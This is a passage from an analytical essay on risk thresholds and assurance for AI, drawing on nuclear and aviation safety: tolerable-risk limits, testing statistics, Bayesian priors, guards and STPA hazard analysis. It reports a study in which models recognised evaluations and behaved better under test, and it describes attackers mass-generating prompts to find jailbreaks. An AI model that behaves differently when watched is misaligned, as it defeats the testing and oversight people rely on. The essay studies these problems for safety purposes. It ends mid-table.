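Khlaaf and West take much of their argument from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. Starr noticed that people count harm in two ways that often conflict. Under an individual value system, each further day that a person is disabled counts more than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. Under a societal value system, the two cases are equally bad because harm is measured by the total number of days of disability.

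Engineers distinguish individual risk, which is one person's chance of dying in a year, from societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. In a city of a million people, one hazard might kill a single resident every year, while another has a one in a million chance each year of killing everybody. Both hazards carry the same individual risk and the same average number of deaths, but hardly anyone would regulate them in the same way. A limit on individual risk alone would treat them as equal, even though much of the worry about advanced AI is about events that kill many people at once.

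Khlaaf and West report that Starr thought democratic governments mix the two value systems, while autocratic powers and military organisations rely too heavily on the societal one to preserve themselves. He also thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and West conclude that developers who set their own thresholds have taken over the public's decision about how much risk to accept, including how many deaths. They call this a sign of autocratic values. Calling this autocratic adds little, since a firm that sets the safety standard for its own product has a conflict of interest under any form of government.

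### Where the nuclear numbers came from

Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed an upper limit on the risk from a nuclear plant and a lower target for designers. The limit was about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, which he considered equal to the risks people normally accept in everyday life. He set the target well below the limit because engineers can only estimate a plant's risk by analysing its design, and their estimate might be far from the true risk.

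Khlaaf and West give the lower target in a footnote as 10^-8, or 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10^-8 is 0.01 deaths per million. The same mistake already appears in the abstract of Starr's paper, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) repeats it in a history of its own rules, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). Starr also described the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. Lightning, floods and similar hazards kill roughly one person in a million each year in the United States, and a hundredth of that is 10^-8, so the 0.1 should probably read 0.01.

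The NRC instead decided that a reactor accident may add no more than 0.1% to people's existing risk of sudden death from other accidents, and that a plant may add no more than 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer. If ordinary accidents kill 5 Americans in 10,000 each year, a reactor accident may add a risk of 5 in 10 million a year for the average person living within a mile of the plant. That limit is 1/200 of Starr's upper bound and 50 times his design target.

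Nobody can design a pump to meet "0.1% of accident risk". EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, describes how the NRC worked back from its health goals to targets for the plant. Damage to the reactor core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactivity no more than once in 100,000 years. Engineers can break these targets down further until each pump and valve has its own target.

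Khlaaf and West say that American safety thresholds came largely from "broad democratic deliberations", and they want the same for AI. The NRC's history partly supports this claim. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, an advisory committee drafted trial goals. The NRC then held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and asked for public comments on a proposal. It tested a revised version for two years and adopted a final policy in 1986.

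But this happened decades into the nuclear age. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, and left the Atomic Energy Commission to use its technical expertise to decide what that meant in practice. Regulators then licensed reactors for years without directly addressing how safe was safe enough or measuring the risk they were accepting. The situation in AI today looks very similar, except that a public agency was making the judgement about nuclear power.

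The experts didn't agree on a number either. In *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, written for the RAND Corporation, Solomon and Nelson (1982) assessed about 90 proposed criteria and found that they often differed by orders of magnitude while resting on equally plausible reasons. The NRC's advisers wanted to give a rare accident that kills many people slightly more weight than many small accidents with the same total death toll. Solomon and Nelson disagreed because they thought this would count some of the harm twice.

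Starr's proposal also gives Khlaaf and West only awkward support, because it relied heavily on the industry's self-interest. He argued that companies protecting their investment may often want more safety than the public would demand. The NRC would check that companies acted on that interest, and would set its own rules for features that protect only the public, such as the containment building. This reasoning works much less well for AI. A meltdown destroys the owner's reactor, but an AI developer's computers keep running after its model helps a criminal, so the developer has less self-interested reason to be careful. Khlaaf and West are therefore probably right that someone other than the developer has to set the limit, even though the nuclear precedent supports them less clearly than they suggest.

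### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and West use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing the established meanings of engineering terms with vague new ones. They start with "safety" itself, which AI developers often use to mean that a model has the right goals or lacks dangerous abilities. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still be hazardous, so testing its goals can't replace analyzing its hazards.

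Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about the use of the term "safety case". Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company uses a safety case to set a robustness target for its safeguards. Khlaaf and West think this is backwards. In their view, the threshold should come first, from a judgement about tolerable risk, and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. A company that uses one document for both purposes could choose a target that its system already meets. Anthropic proposed an "affirmative case" that its models won't try on their own to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and West object that Anthropic gave no probability and didn't define "catastrophe", "undermine" or "autonomously".

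The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term usually means probing a model for harmful answers, which developers then use to patch its safeguards. Khlaaf and West think "stress testing" would be a better name for this. They also think it falls short as stress testing, because the testers have no particular use of the model in mind.

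They worry most that a military official responsible for a system will see the words "safety case" and assume it meets defence standards. They criticise the US Defense Department's Task Force Lima, which assessed general-purpose models for military use, for evaluating capabilities instead of applying the department's usual methods. Those methods check a system against the requirements of a specific job.

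The differences in meaning are real, but Khlaaf and West give less evidence of their effects. Their most serious example is Gaza, where the Israeli military used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. This is a good example of an army relying on undertested software, but nothing in it suggests that a loose definition of "safety case" persuaded anyone to do so.

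### Working back from a tolerable risk

To find the safety integrity level that a safeguard needs, engineers divide how often the harm would happen without it by how often society will tolerate it. Khlaaf and West give the usual four levels:

| Level | Factor by which the safeguard reduces risk | Chance that it fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1% to 1% |
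| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

They call these levels an example of risk thresholds, but strictly speaking the level follows from the threshold.

Suppose a model is good enough at hacking to help someone black out a whole region. (The figures here are invented.) The government decides to tolerate one such blackout in 100,000 years. Analysts estimate that without safeguards, people would use the model to cause one every 20 years. The safeguards have to cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, which is a level 3 requirement. They may let through only 1 in 5,000 of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

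A developer with a capability threshold starts from what the model can do. Suppose its testers find that the model can break into a power grid's control systems. The model has crossed the threshold, so the developer adds safeguards, which stop 99% of attempts. That would still allow a blackout every 2,000 years, 50 times as often as the government will tolerate. But 99% sounds impressive, and the developer has no limit on acceptable risk to compare it with.

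The capability threshold also doesn't depend on how many people use the model. If use grows tenfold and attacks grow with it, attackers would use the model to cause a blackout every 2 years without safeguards. The developer would then need to reduce the risk by a factor of 50,000, which is level 4, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed. A weaker model might fall just short of the threshold and need no extra safeguards. But if people could use it to cause a blackout every 200 years, the risk would still be 500 times the government's limit.

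If ten companies sold models like this, each would have to be ten times safer to keep the country within its limit. No developer can work out its share alone, so there is a practical reason, as well as the democratic one, for a public body to set the threshold.

Capability thresholds are still useful as early warnings. A developer can find out whether a model can attack a power grid long before anyone can estimate how often people would try, so its testers would know which risks to analyse first. Even after deriving a requirement, the developer would still have to test enough to show that its safeguards fail only once in 5,000 attempts.

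### What the frameworks leave unstated

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a similar complaint in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025), though they start from a very different view, that frontier AI research is very likely to end in a disaster on the scale of human extinction. They published the paper through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but speak only for themselves. They reviewed OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 and the ones that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in early 2025. None of the five companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or described a process for estimating it in numbers.

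OpenAI came closest to stating how much risk it would accept. It allowed itself to keep developing a model that it rated "high" risk after all safeguards, and its definition of "high" included automated cyberattacks on well-defended targets. Collman and colleagues think this is far too much risk, but they prefer a stated limit to none.

Collman and colleagues use "unreasonable confidence" to mean the unstated assumption that any risk a framework leaves out is small enough to ignore. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that none of the threats it wasn't evaluating posed a substantial risk. It also left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand the subject well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a risk should be left out because it is below X%, not because it is poorly understood. They also point out that Anthropic considers the unexamined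 threats one at a time rather than together. Fifty threats with a 0.1% chance each would add up to nearly 5%.

Google DeepMind looks for the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm by the main routes its staff can foresee. Collman and colleagues doubt that such a set exists. A model might help create an engineered disease because it knows a lot of practical biology, learns any skill quickly, or plans and delegates well. Testers who check only its knowledge of biology would miss the other two abilities.

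One proposal is for each company to publish figures for the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, how often its tests miss a dangerous ability, and how much residual risk it would accept, and to explain how it got them. A rough guess would do at first, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by a route nobody has anticipated, because a 20% chance and a 0.2% chance call for very different decisions. Its proponents accept that critics would attack the numbers and say that this is partly the point.

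A company under commercial pressure could put the risk from unknown dangers at 0.01% as easily as 5%, and outsiders couldn't refute the guess. The figures would help only if someone could examine the reasoning behind them and act on it. Collman and colleagues seem aware of this, since they suggest closed sessions with auditors and regulators who have the power to stop the work. They also predict that honest figures would show the companies should stop, but a reader who thinks the danger is small has just as much reason to want to see the figures.

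### Anthropic's promise to pause

The companies can also change their thresholds whenever they like. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example because its promises were unusually specific. In the March 2025 version, Anthropic committed to pausing development if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had by then deleted an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause.

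Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's page on the policy describes a comprehensive rewrite built on risk reports and "Frontier Safety Roadmaps". Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and the newsletter Transformer both reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

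This makes the threshold depend on other companies. Anthropic could pause in March but carry on in June because a rival had caught up, even though its model, the safeguards and the danger from the model were the same in both months.

There is a serious argument for judging a developer's risk against what would happen if it stopped. Suppose the world faces a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe if the most careful developer stops, because less careful ones take its place, and a 9% chance if it continues. Its own models might account for 2 percentage points of that 9%. A fixed limit below 2% on the risk from its own models would force it to stop, which would raise the total risk to 10%.

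But every developer can believe it is the careful one, and then nobody stops. The argument also depends on an estimate of the two totals. Collman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had never published such an estimate to show that its work reduced risk overall. Anthropic's new risk reports could include one. Khlaaf and West reject this kind of reasoning altogether when developers apply it to a race with China, and point out that Starr proposed his limits during a real nuclear arms race.

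One of the NRC's goals was that nuclear power should be no more dangerous than other viable ways of generating electricity. The NRC also kept its 0.1% limits, so a plant couldn't excuse an excessive risk to its neighbours by pointing out that coal was worse. An AI developer could likewise promise to be safer than its rivals and also name a level of risk at which it would stop, even if its rivals were riskier.

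### Whether anyone can put a number on it

A government can choose a tolerable risk without any data, as it did in the blackout example, so it can set one even for a kind of harm that has never happened. Some people object that nobody can give such a figure, but they confuse the tolerable risk with the actual risk, which has to be estimated. For AI, that estimate may be little better than a guess. In the blackout example, nobody knows how to get the analysts' figure of "one every 20 years."

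Nuclear engineers also had no method for calculating the overall risk from a reactor until the Reactor Safety Study appeared in 1975. Solomon and Nelson report that its best estimate was one core melt in 20,000 years of operation, within the limit of one in 10,000 that the NRC later proposed. But at 95% confidence the figure was one in 2,500, so engineers couldn't be confident that reactors met the limit. The NRC went ahead with the limit anyway and told its staff to use the numbers as an aid to judgement, alongside its existing regulations.

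The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its safety goals, saying it had no basis for measuring those risks. This precedent is a better defense of AI developers who don't quantify risk than any their critics discuss. The developers' frameworks deal in large part with deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using a chatbot, and developers can hardly be expected to measure that risk if the NRC couldn't measure the risk of sabotage. The defense is weaker for accidents and failures in ordinary use, which developers can at least count.

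Another proposal is to skip the question of tolerable risk and require only that an AI system do as well as the average person. Khlaaf and West reject this because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason to look closely at how a system fails. But they go too far in excluding the comparison from defence altogether, since it matters whether a machine or a person would kill fewer people doing the same job.

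Khlaaf and West want explicit risk thresholds, and so do Collman and colleagues, but each group would probably reject the other's. Khlaaf and West regard existential risk from AI as speculation that helps companies avoid scrutiny. They want elected and judicial bodies, together with civil society, to set limits for specific uses, in terms that engineers can verify. Collman and colleagues want a limit on the total risk, including dangers nobody has thought of yet, which engineers could not verify in the same way. For example, a strict legal limit on how often a military system may pick the wrong target would give Khlaaf and West much of what they ask for but do almost nothing about the risk that worries Collman and colleagues.

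## How much safety testing can show

The power-grid safeguard in the previous section had to stop all but 1 in 5,000 attacks. To establish that by testing alone, a developer would have to stage about 15,000 attacks and see the safeguard stop every one. Establishing a rate of 1 in 5 million would take 15 million attacks. Safety engineers have used this arithmetic since the early 1990s to argue that nobody can establish very low failure rates by testing. The arithmetic also applies to AI models, which have some problems that aircraft software doesn't.

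### The arithmetic of a clean record

Say a system fails each test with probability p, and one test has no effect on the next. The system passes a single test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n passes and no failures wants to know how large p could still be. She rules out any value that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value she can't rule out is the solution of

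(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it a 95% upper bound. A system worse than the bound would get through the tests less than one time in twenty.

A developer who runs 1,000 test prompts and gets no harmful answers can claim a failure rate below about 0.3%. If people send the model a million similar prompts a day, it could still give about 3,000 harmful answers daily.

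Regulators sometimes ask that an aircraft function fail catastrophically less than once in a billion (10^9) hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why regulators might want such a low rate. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that function, and an aircraft has many such functions. But to show by testing that a function meets the requirement, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

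Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, did the same sum for driverless cars in 2016. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. (A later section looks at the crash rates of real fleets.)

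Testing works well for ordinary claims, though. The invented hospital from the first section found that its triage model had rated 10 of 10,000 past emergencies too low. The formula is different with ten failures, but the 95% upper bound is about 17 in 10,000, or 1 in 590, which is below the hospital's limit of 1 in 500. Relatively few tests can also refute an extreme claim. If a model failed only once in a million prompts, a tester would have a 0.1% chance of seeing any failure in 1,000 tests, so even one failure is strong evidence against the claim.

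### Three ways around it that didn't work for aircraft

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways to get around this calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

Engineers can shorten a test by running many copies at once, but it can still take too long. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and aircraft computers cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

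Engineers could instead fix each bug as it turns up and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Programmers run into the frequent bugs first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less.

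The remaining option is to test faster than real time, which can work for a slow system. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, the test would take about 16 months by Butler and Finelli's method. Faster testing did not help with flight controls, which read ten or more inputs a second.

Developers can test language models much faster than flight controls, because they can send a model millions of prompts in parallel. The difficulty is in grading the answers. Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. AI developers often use another model as the grader, and it makes mistakes. If the grader detects only half of the harmful answers, a clean run of n prompts supports an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n, because the tester would record only half of the failures.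 A million automatically graded prompts could therefore be good evidence, provided that someone has measured how many harmful answers the grader misses and that the prompts suit the claim being tested.

### Why the bound fits AI models badly

To use the 3/n bound, a tester needs test inputs that resemble real use, because reliability, like safety, depends on the environment. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another.

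Developers mostly write safety prompts themselves or have a model write them, so the prompts aren't a random sample of the conversations the model will have. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 in 50 conversations about drug overdoses in a less common language, and 1 in 10,000 of all conversations are about drug overdoses in that language. A set of 1,000 English prompts would not reveal the problem, but with 100 million conversations a day, the model would give dangerous advice 200 times a day. A developer could do better by sampling from its users' past conversations, although this would miss the new things people will use a more capable model for.

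The tests also have to be independent. A test set of 1,000 prompts might consist of 50 basic requests, each reworded 20 times. If the model treats all the rewordings alike, the developer has really run 50 tests, and the bound is 6% instead of 0.3%.

A good sample of prompts still isn't enough if the model can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published the experiment on scheming that the York researchers cite. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being evaluated, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made the models behave better. Evaluation awareness reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. A tester could discard the tests that the model recognised. If the tester discards 206 of 1,000 clean tests, the bound rises only from 0.30% to 0.38%. This correction is too small, because it assumes that the model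 mentions its suspicion every time and that the recognised tests are no different from the rest. Tests that offer a model an unusually tempting chance to misbehave are probably also among the easiest to recognise.

Attackers cause a different problem, because they search for failures. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10 million prompts would almost certainly pass 1,000 random tests, and ordinary users would seldom see it fail. But an attacker who automatically generates 10 million variations has about a 63% chance of finding a prompt that works. The attacker can then post it online, and the failure rate for people who copy it might be close to 100%, so no single failure rate p describes both them and ordinary users.

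Red-teaming is a better test of this danger because the red team searches too. But its prompts aren't a random sample, so a developer can't apply the 3/n bound to them. If the team finds nothing, the developer has learned only that these people found nothing with the time and skill they had. Bloomfield and Rushby classify red-teaming as a weak form of assurance.

Finally, the bound covers only the version the developer tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failures. Updates to AI models are harder to check than ordinary software fixes, because further training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Strictly speaking, each update resets n to zero. A developer can easily rerun the old prompts, but if it has trained the new version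 to do well on them, the second clean run is much weaker evidence than the first.

### What prior knowledge is worth

Engineers who defend less testing reasonably reply that nobody starts from complete ignorance. They know who built the system and how, and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account, because a person states how strongly they believe something before seeing the evidence and then updates that belief by a fixed rule.

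Littlewood and Strigini calculated how likely a system is to keep running without failure, both with and without strong prior beliefs about its reliability. For someone with no prior belief, a system that has run for n hours without failing has a probability of n/(n + t) of surviving another t hours. It has a 1 in 2 chance of lasting another n hours and a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 10n. Someone with a strong prior belief that the system is reliable can reach a much higher probability, but it comes almost entirely from that belief rather than from the testing. An engineer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours must have more or less believed it before the tests began.

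One possible justification for such a belief is the company's record. If a development method has produced an acceptable system all n times it was used, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an AI developer whose nine models have all been acceptable, that is 10/11, or about 91%. Even this is probably too high, because it assumes that the tenth model is like the other nine, and developers build frontier models to do things that earlier ones couldn't. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with failure-free tests gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

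Later work on conservative Bayesian inference gives the reply more support. In this method, an engineer starts with one limited prior belief, such as 95% confidence that the software has no serious faults, and assumes the worst about everything else. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that with 95% prior confidence, n hours without failure can support a claim of about 10n more hours without failure.

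If a faulty system fails at a constant rate, and we pick the rate that makes the prediction worst, the chance of getting through another 10n hours is still about 96%, far better than 1 in 11. But the engineer was already 95% sure that the system would never fail, so the testing has added a little over one percentage point.

Still, the method helps explain how an airline fleet could earn trust. After 5,000 test-flight hours without a failure, the manufacturer has grounds for 50,000 hours of early service, and a clean record there supports 500,000. Six tenfold steps lead from the test flights to 5 billion hours. This works only if the fleet grows slowly, the design stays the same and someone stops to investigate each failure. AI developers could copy part of this by releasing a model in stages, but they would have to move much more slowly than they do now and stop replacing their models every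 few months.

The 95% is harder to justify. Engineers can justify it for aircraft software by reading the code and checking it against precise requirements, but nobody can do this for a large neural network. Developers also already know that their models have serious faults, because testers keep finding prompts that produce harmful answers, so an engineer can't start from the belief that a model probably has none. An engineer could start from a weaker belief, such as that the failure rate is below some small figure, but would need grounds for that figure too. Conservative Bayesian methods therefore support the reply for software that people can inspect, but give it little support for frontier models.

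Aviation has not passed the test that AI fails, because the one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft excludes software faults. The authorities decided that no method of estimating those faults deserved enough confidence, so they rely on guidelines for good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient. The general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing of software, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

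Aircraft software has nevertheless performed extremely well, so evidence about how software is developed must be worth more than anyone could establish in advance with the 1993 formulas. But a good record can also mislead. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

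### Building so that less depends on the model

Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion was to design the system around a computer so that its software doesn't need to be ultra-reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance under which an engineer could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed greater reliability had to have a separate safety mechanism.

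Bloomfield and Rushby apply this thinking to AI. Their main claim is that confidence in a critical system has to come from its architecture, meaning how the parts fit together and what each is allowed to do, rather than from the behaviour of a component that nobody understands. The opaque component handles the complex task, and a simpler one, called a guard, checks that the system stays within safe limits. Defence in depth means using several such layers of protection.

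A guard can be simple because it doesn't have to model the inner workings of the system it protects. Operators can judge the state of a reactor core from a few measurements, such as pressure, temperature and flow. Engineers work out the range of states in which the system is safe, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a viability domain, and the guard intervenes when the system approaches the edge of that range.

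One of their examples is an aircraft confined to a set area by a geofence. Suppose an AI pilot would leave the area once in 1,000 hours, and a guard that ends the flight at the boundary fails once in 10,000 times (the figures are invented). If the two failures are independent, the aircraft escapes once in 10 million hours. Showing that the AI pilot alone is this safe would take 30 million hours of flying without leaving the area. With the guard, engineers need about 3,000 such hours for the pilot and 30,000 trials of the guard without a failure, and they can run the guard trials on a bench. They can also read the guard's code, which makes the 95% prior belief plausible for the guard, the part that matters most.

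This argument assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and as with the triage model and its nurses, they may not. If the pilot and the guard use the same satellite signal, one fault could defeat both. Even components built by separate teams tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which teams wrote several versions of the same program. Having more than one version improved reliability, but much less than independence would predict. Two AI filters that each miss 10% of attacks could have the same problem. If they missed attacks at random, only 1% would get past both, but if both miss requests written in code, the figure could still be 10%.

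The approach suits a narrowly defined function. The hospital could add a rule that any patient with dangerously low blood pressure gets the top urgency rating, whatever rating the model gives. A programmer could write this rule in an afternoon and test it thoroughly. The rule wouldn't catch heart attacks that leave blood pressure normal, so the hospital would still need its nurses.

A general-purpose model is much harder to guard. A chemistry student and a would-be poisoner may ask nearly the same question, and no simple measurement separates a safe answer from a dangerous one. A guard would need to understand chemistry and people about as well as the model does, so developers use another neural network, which they have to trust for the same weak reasons as the model itself. Some simple guards still work for an agent that acts on a computer. An engineer can cut off its internet access, cap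 its spending or require a person to approve each payment. But each of these limits takes away some of the versatility that makes people want general-purpose agents.

Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the company and national frameworks they examined because none mentioned guards or other architectural protection. The frameworks relied on weak assurance and then on adjusting the model itself, which they say "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". They made an exception for "guaranteed safe" AI, a research programme in which an automatic verifier checks a system against a formal specification and a model of the world, though they think it covers only three of their eight engineering steps. Their criticism is now somewhat out of date, at least for OpenAI, which says it relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training. It still applies fully to inability arguments, which depend entirely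 on tests of the opaque part of the system.

Their later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), contrasts "safe use of AI" with "safe AI" and argues that the field should pursue safe use but is drifting towards safe AI. They are right about triage models and aircraft. But a model that anybody can download and run at home may have no surrounding system for an engineer to design, in which case safety depends on the model's behaviour alone.

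### Putting a number on an argument

Some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a whole safety case deserves. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on part of the hacking template that the York researchers criticised. They used two methods from Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to building safety cases. The assessor multiplies the confidence in each part of the argument in one method and adds up the doubts in the other.

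The fragment had only seven parts, and Barrett and colleagues needed to be 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in its conclusion. Multiplying the seven confidence levels gives about 95% (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95), and adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of 4.9%. A full case is much bigger. With 70 parts at 99.3% each, confidence in the conclusion would fall to 61% by multiplication or 51% by addition, and getting back to 95% would take about 99.93% confidence in every part. It is hard to imagine anyone justifying that figure for a claim like "our testers got the model to perform at its best".

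Their result depends on every part of the argument having to hold. A developer could do better with two separate arguments for the same claim. If each is 90% likely to be sound and they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. The gain would be much smaller if both arguments relied on the same capability tests.

A developer can also raise its confidence by claiming less. It will find it easier to defend a claim that the probability of damage above a certain amount is no more than a certain percentage than a claim that "the system poses no cyber risk". Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting such a figure inside the argument, where the developer has to justify it. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to a weather forecaster's confidence in her predictions, which is 95% if 19 in 20 of them have come true. The main weakness of these confidence figures for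 frontier AI is that they can't be checked in this way, because nobody has a collection of frontier safety cases that later proved right or wrong.

The numbers for the individual parts have to come from judgement. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them after seeing one another's reasons. Their panel consists entirely of language models, which is a little awkward when the question is how confident we should be that a language model is safe. They argue that this makes the estimates reproducible and potentially more transparent than a human panel's. They may be right, but a panel can reproduce the same wrong answer every time, and models trained on much the same text are likely to share their mistakes.

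In 2017, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, reviewed proposals for calculating confidence. They found that proponents usually offered an example in which the answer looked sensible, and seldom tested their methods by experiment or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway then constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible results, and concluded that nobody should use such methods to help decide whether to put a critical system into service without better evidence that they work.

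The triage case shows how a formula can go wrong. The hospital might be 99% confident in the model's test results, 99% in the trial with planted errors, and only 10% confident that nurses catch the model's own errors as often as planted ones. Averaging the three gives 69%, which looks passable even though the argument has almost certainly failed. Multiplying them gives about 10%, which is more sensible. Neither method accounts for the night when the network is down, because the hospital never put it in the tree.

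Barrett and colleagues admit that credible numbers are very hard to get, but they recommend making estimates anyway because doing so improves the safety case. To produce an estimate, a developer has to list its doubts, and it can then start with those that would lower the estimate most and take the least effort to resolve. Barrett and colleagues also want outsiders to look for doubts, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. A rough guess is enough to help a developer decide what to test. Whether the hospital's confidence in the nurses' corrections is 10% or 30%, that is the claim to test next.

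## What hazard analysis finds in AI systems

Engineers use hazard analysis to find hazards missing from a safety case, such as the network failure that the hospital left out. They describe a system, go through the description in a fixed order and ask at each point how the system could hurt someone.

AI developers rely more on capability evaluations than on hazard analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic method. Developers learn little from capability evaluations about hazards such as a reviewer who trusts the wrong report or a manager who is slow to switch a system off.

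### Parts and interactions

Suppose an online pharmacy lets an AI coding agent change its live software. An automated check runs a set of tests on every change, and a human reviewer then approves or rejects it. (The pharmacy is invented.)

An engineer could analyse this arrangement with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an old method with a record in the space shuttle programme and nuclear power. She takes one component at a time and lists the ways it could fail. For each failure she notes the effect, the cause and how anyone would notice, and she scores its severity, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it from 1 to 10. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number. If the automated check crashes and lets every change through, she might score it 7 × 2 × 3 = 42. If the reviewer overlooks a bug, she might score it 7 × 5 × 6 = 210, so she would deal with the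 reviewer first. (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe a detection score that rises as detection gets *easier*. That must be a slip, because it would make the most noticeable failures look the most dangerous.)

FMEA works well when accidents begin with something breaking. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the model behind System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) because in many accidents in complex software systems, every part does what its designers intended, but together the parts let the system drift into a dangerous state. An analyst using STPA therefore maps who controls what and looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed coding agents at AI companies and chose not to use FMEA because accidents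 can happen without anything breaking.

### A coding agent in four steps

**Losses and hazards.** The pharmacy first decides which outcomes, called losses, it can't accept, such as a patient taking an overdose or the pharmacy being unable to fill orders. The analyst then looks for hazards, which in STPA are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The pharmacy's software is supposed to warn the pharmacist when an order exceeds a medicine's daily limit, so one hazard is that the live software accepts an excessive dose without a warning. The analyst reverses this hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the software must warn about every dose above the limit.

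**Control structure.** Next the analyst draws a diagram of who can give which commands and what information comes back. A manager gives the agent tasks and sets its permissions. The agent submits changes, the automated check can block them, and the reviewer can approve them, reject them or roll them back after they go live. The reviewer gets the test results, complaints from pharmacists and the agent's written explanation of each change. Every controller has a "process model", which is its beliefs about what it controls. The reviewer believes that the warnings still work if all the tests pass.

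**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be dangerous. Here are two of the reviewer's commands:

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
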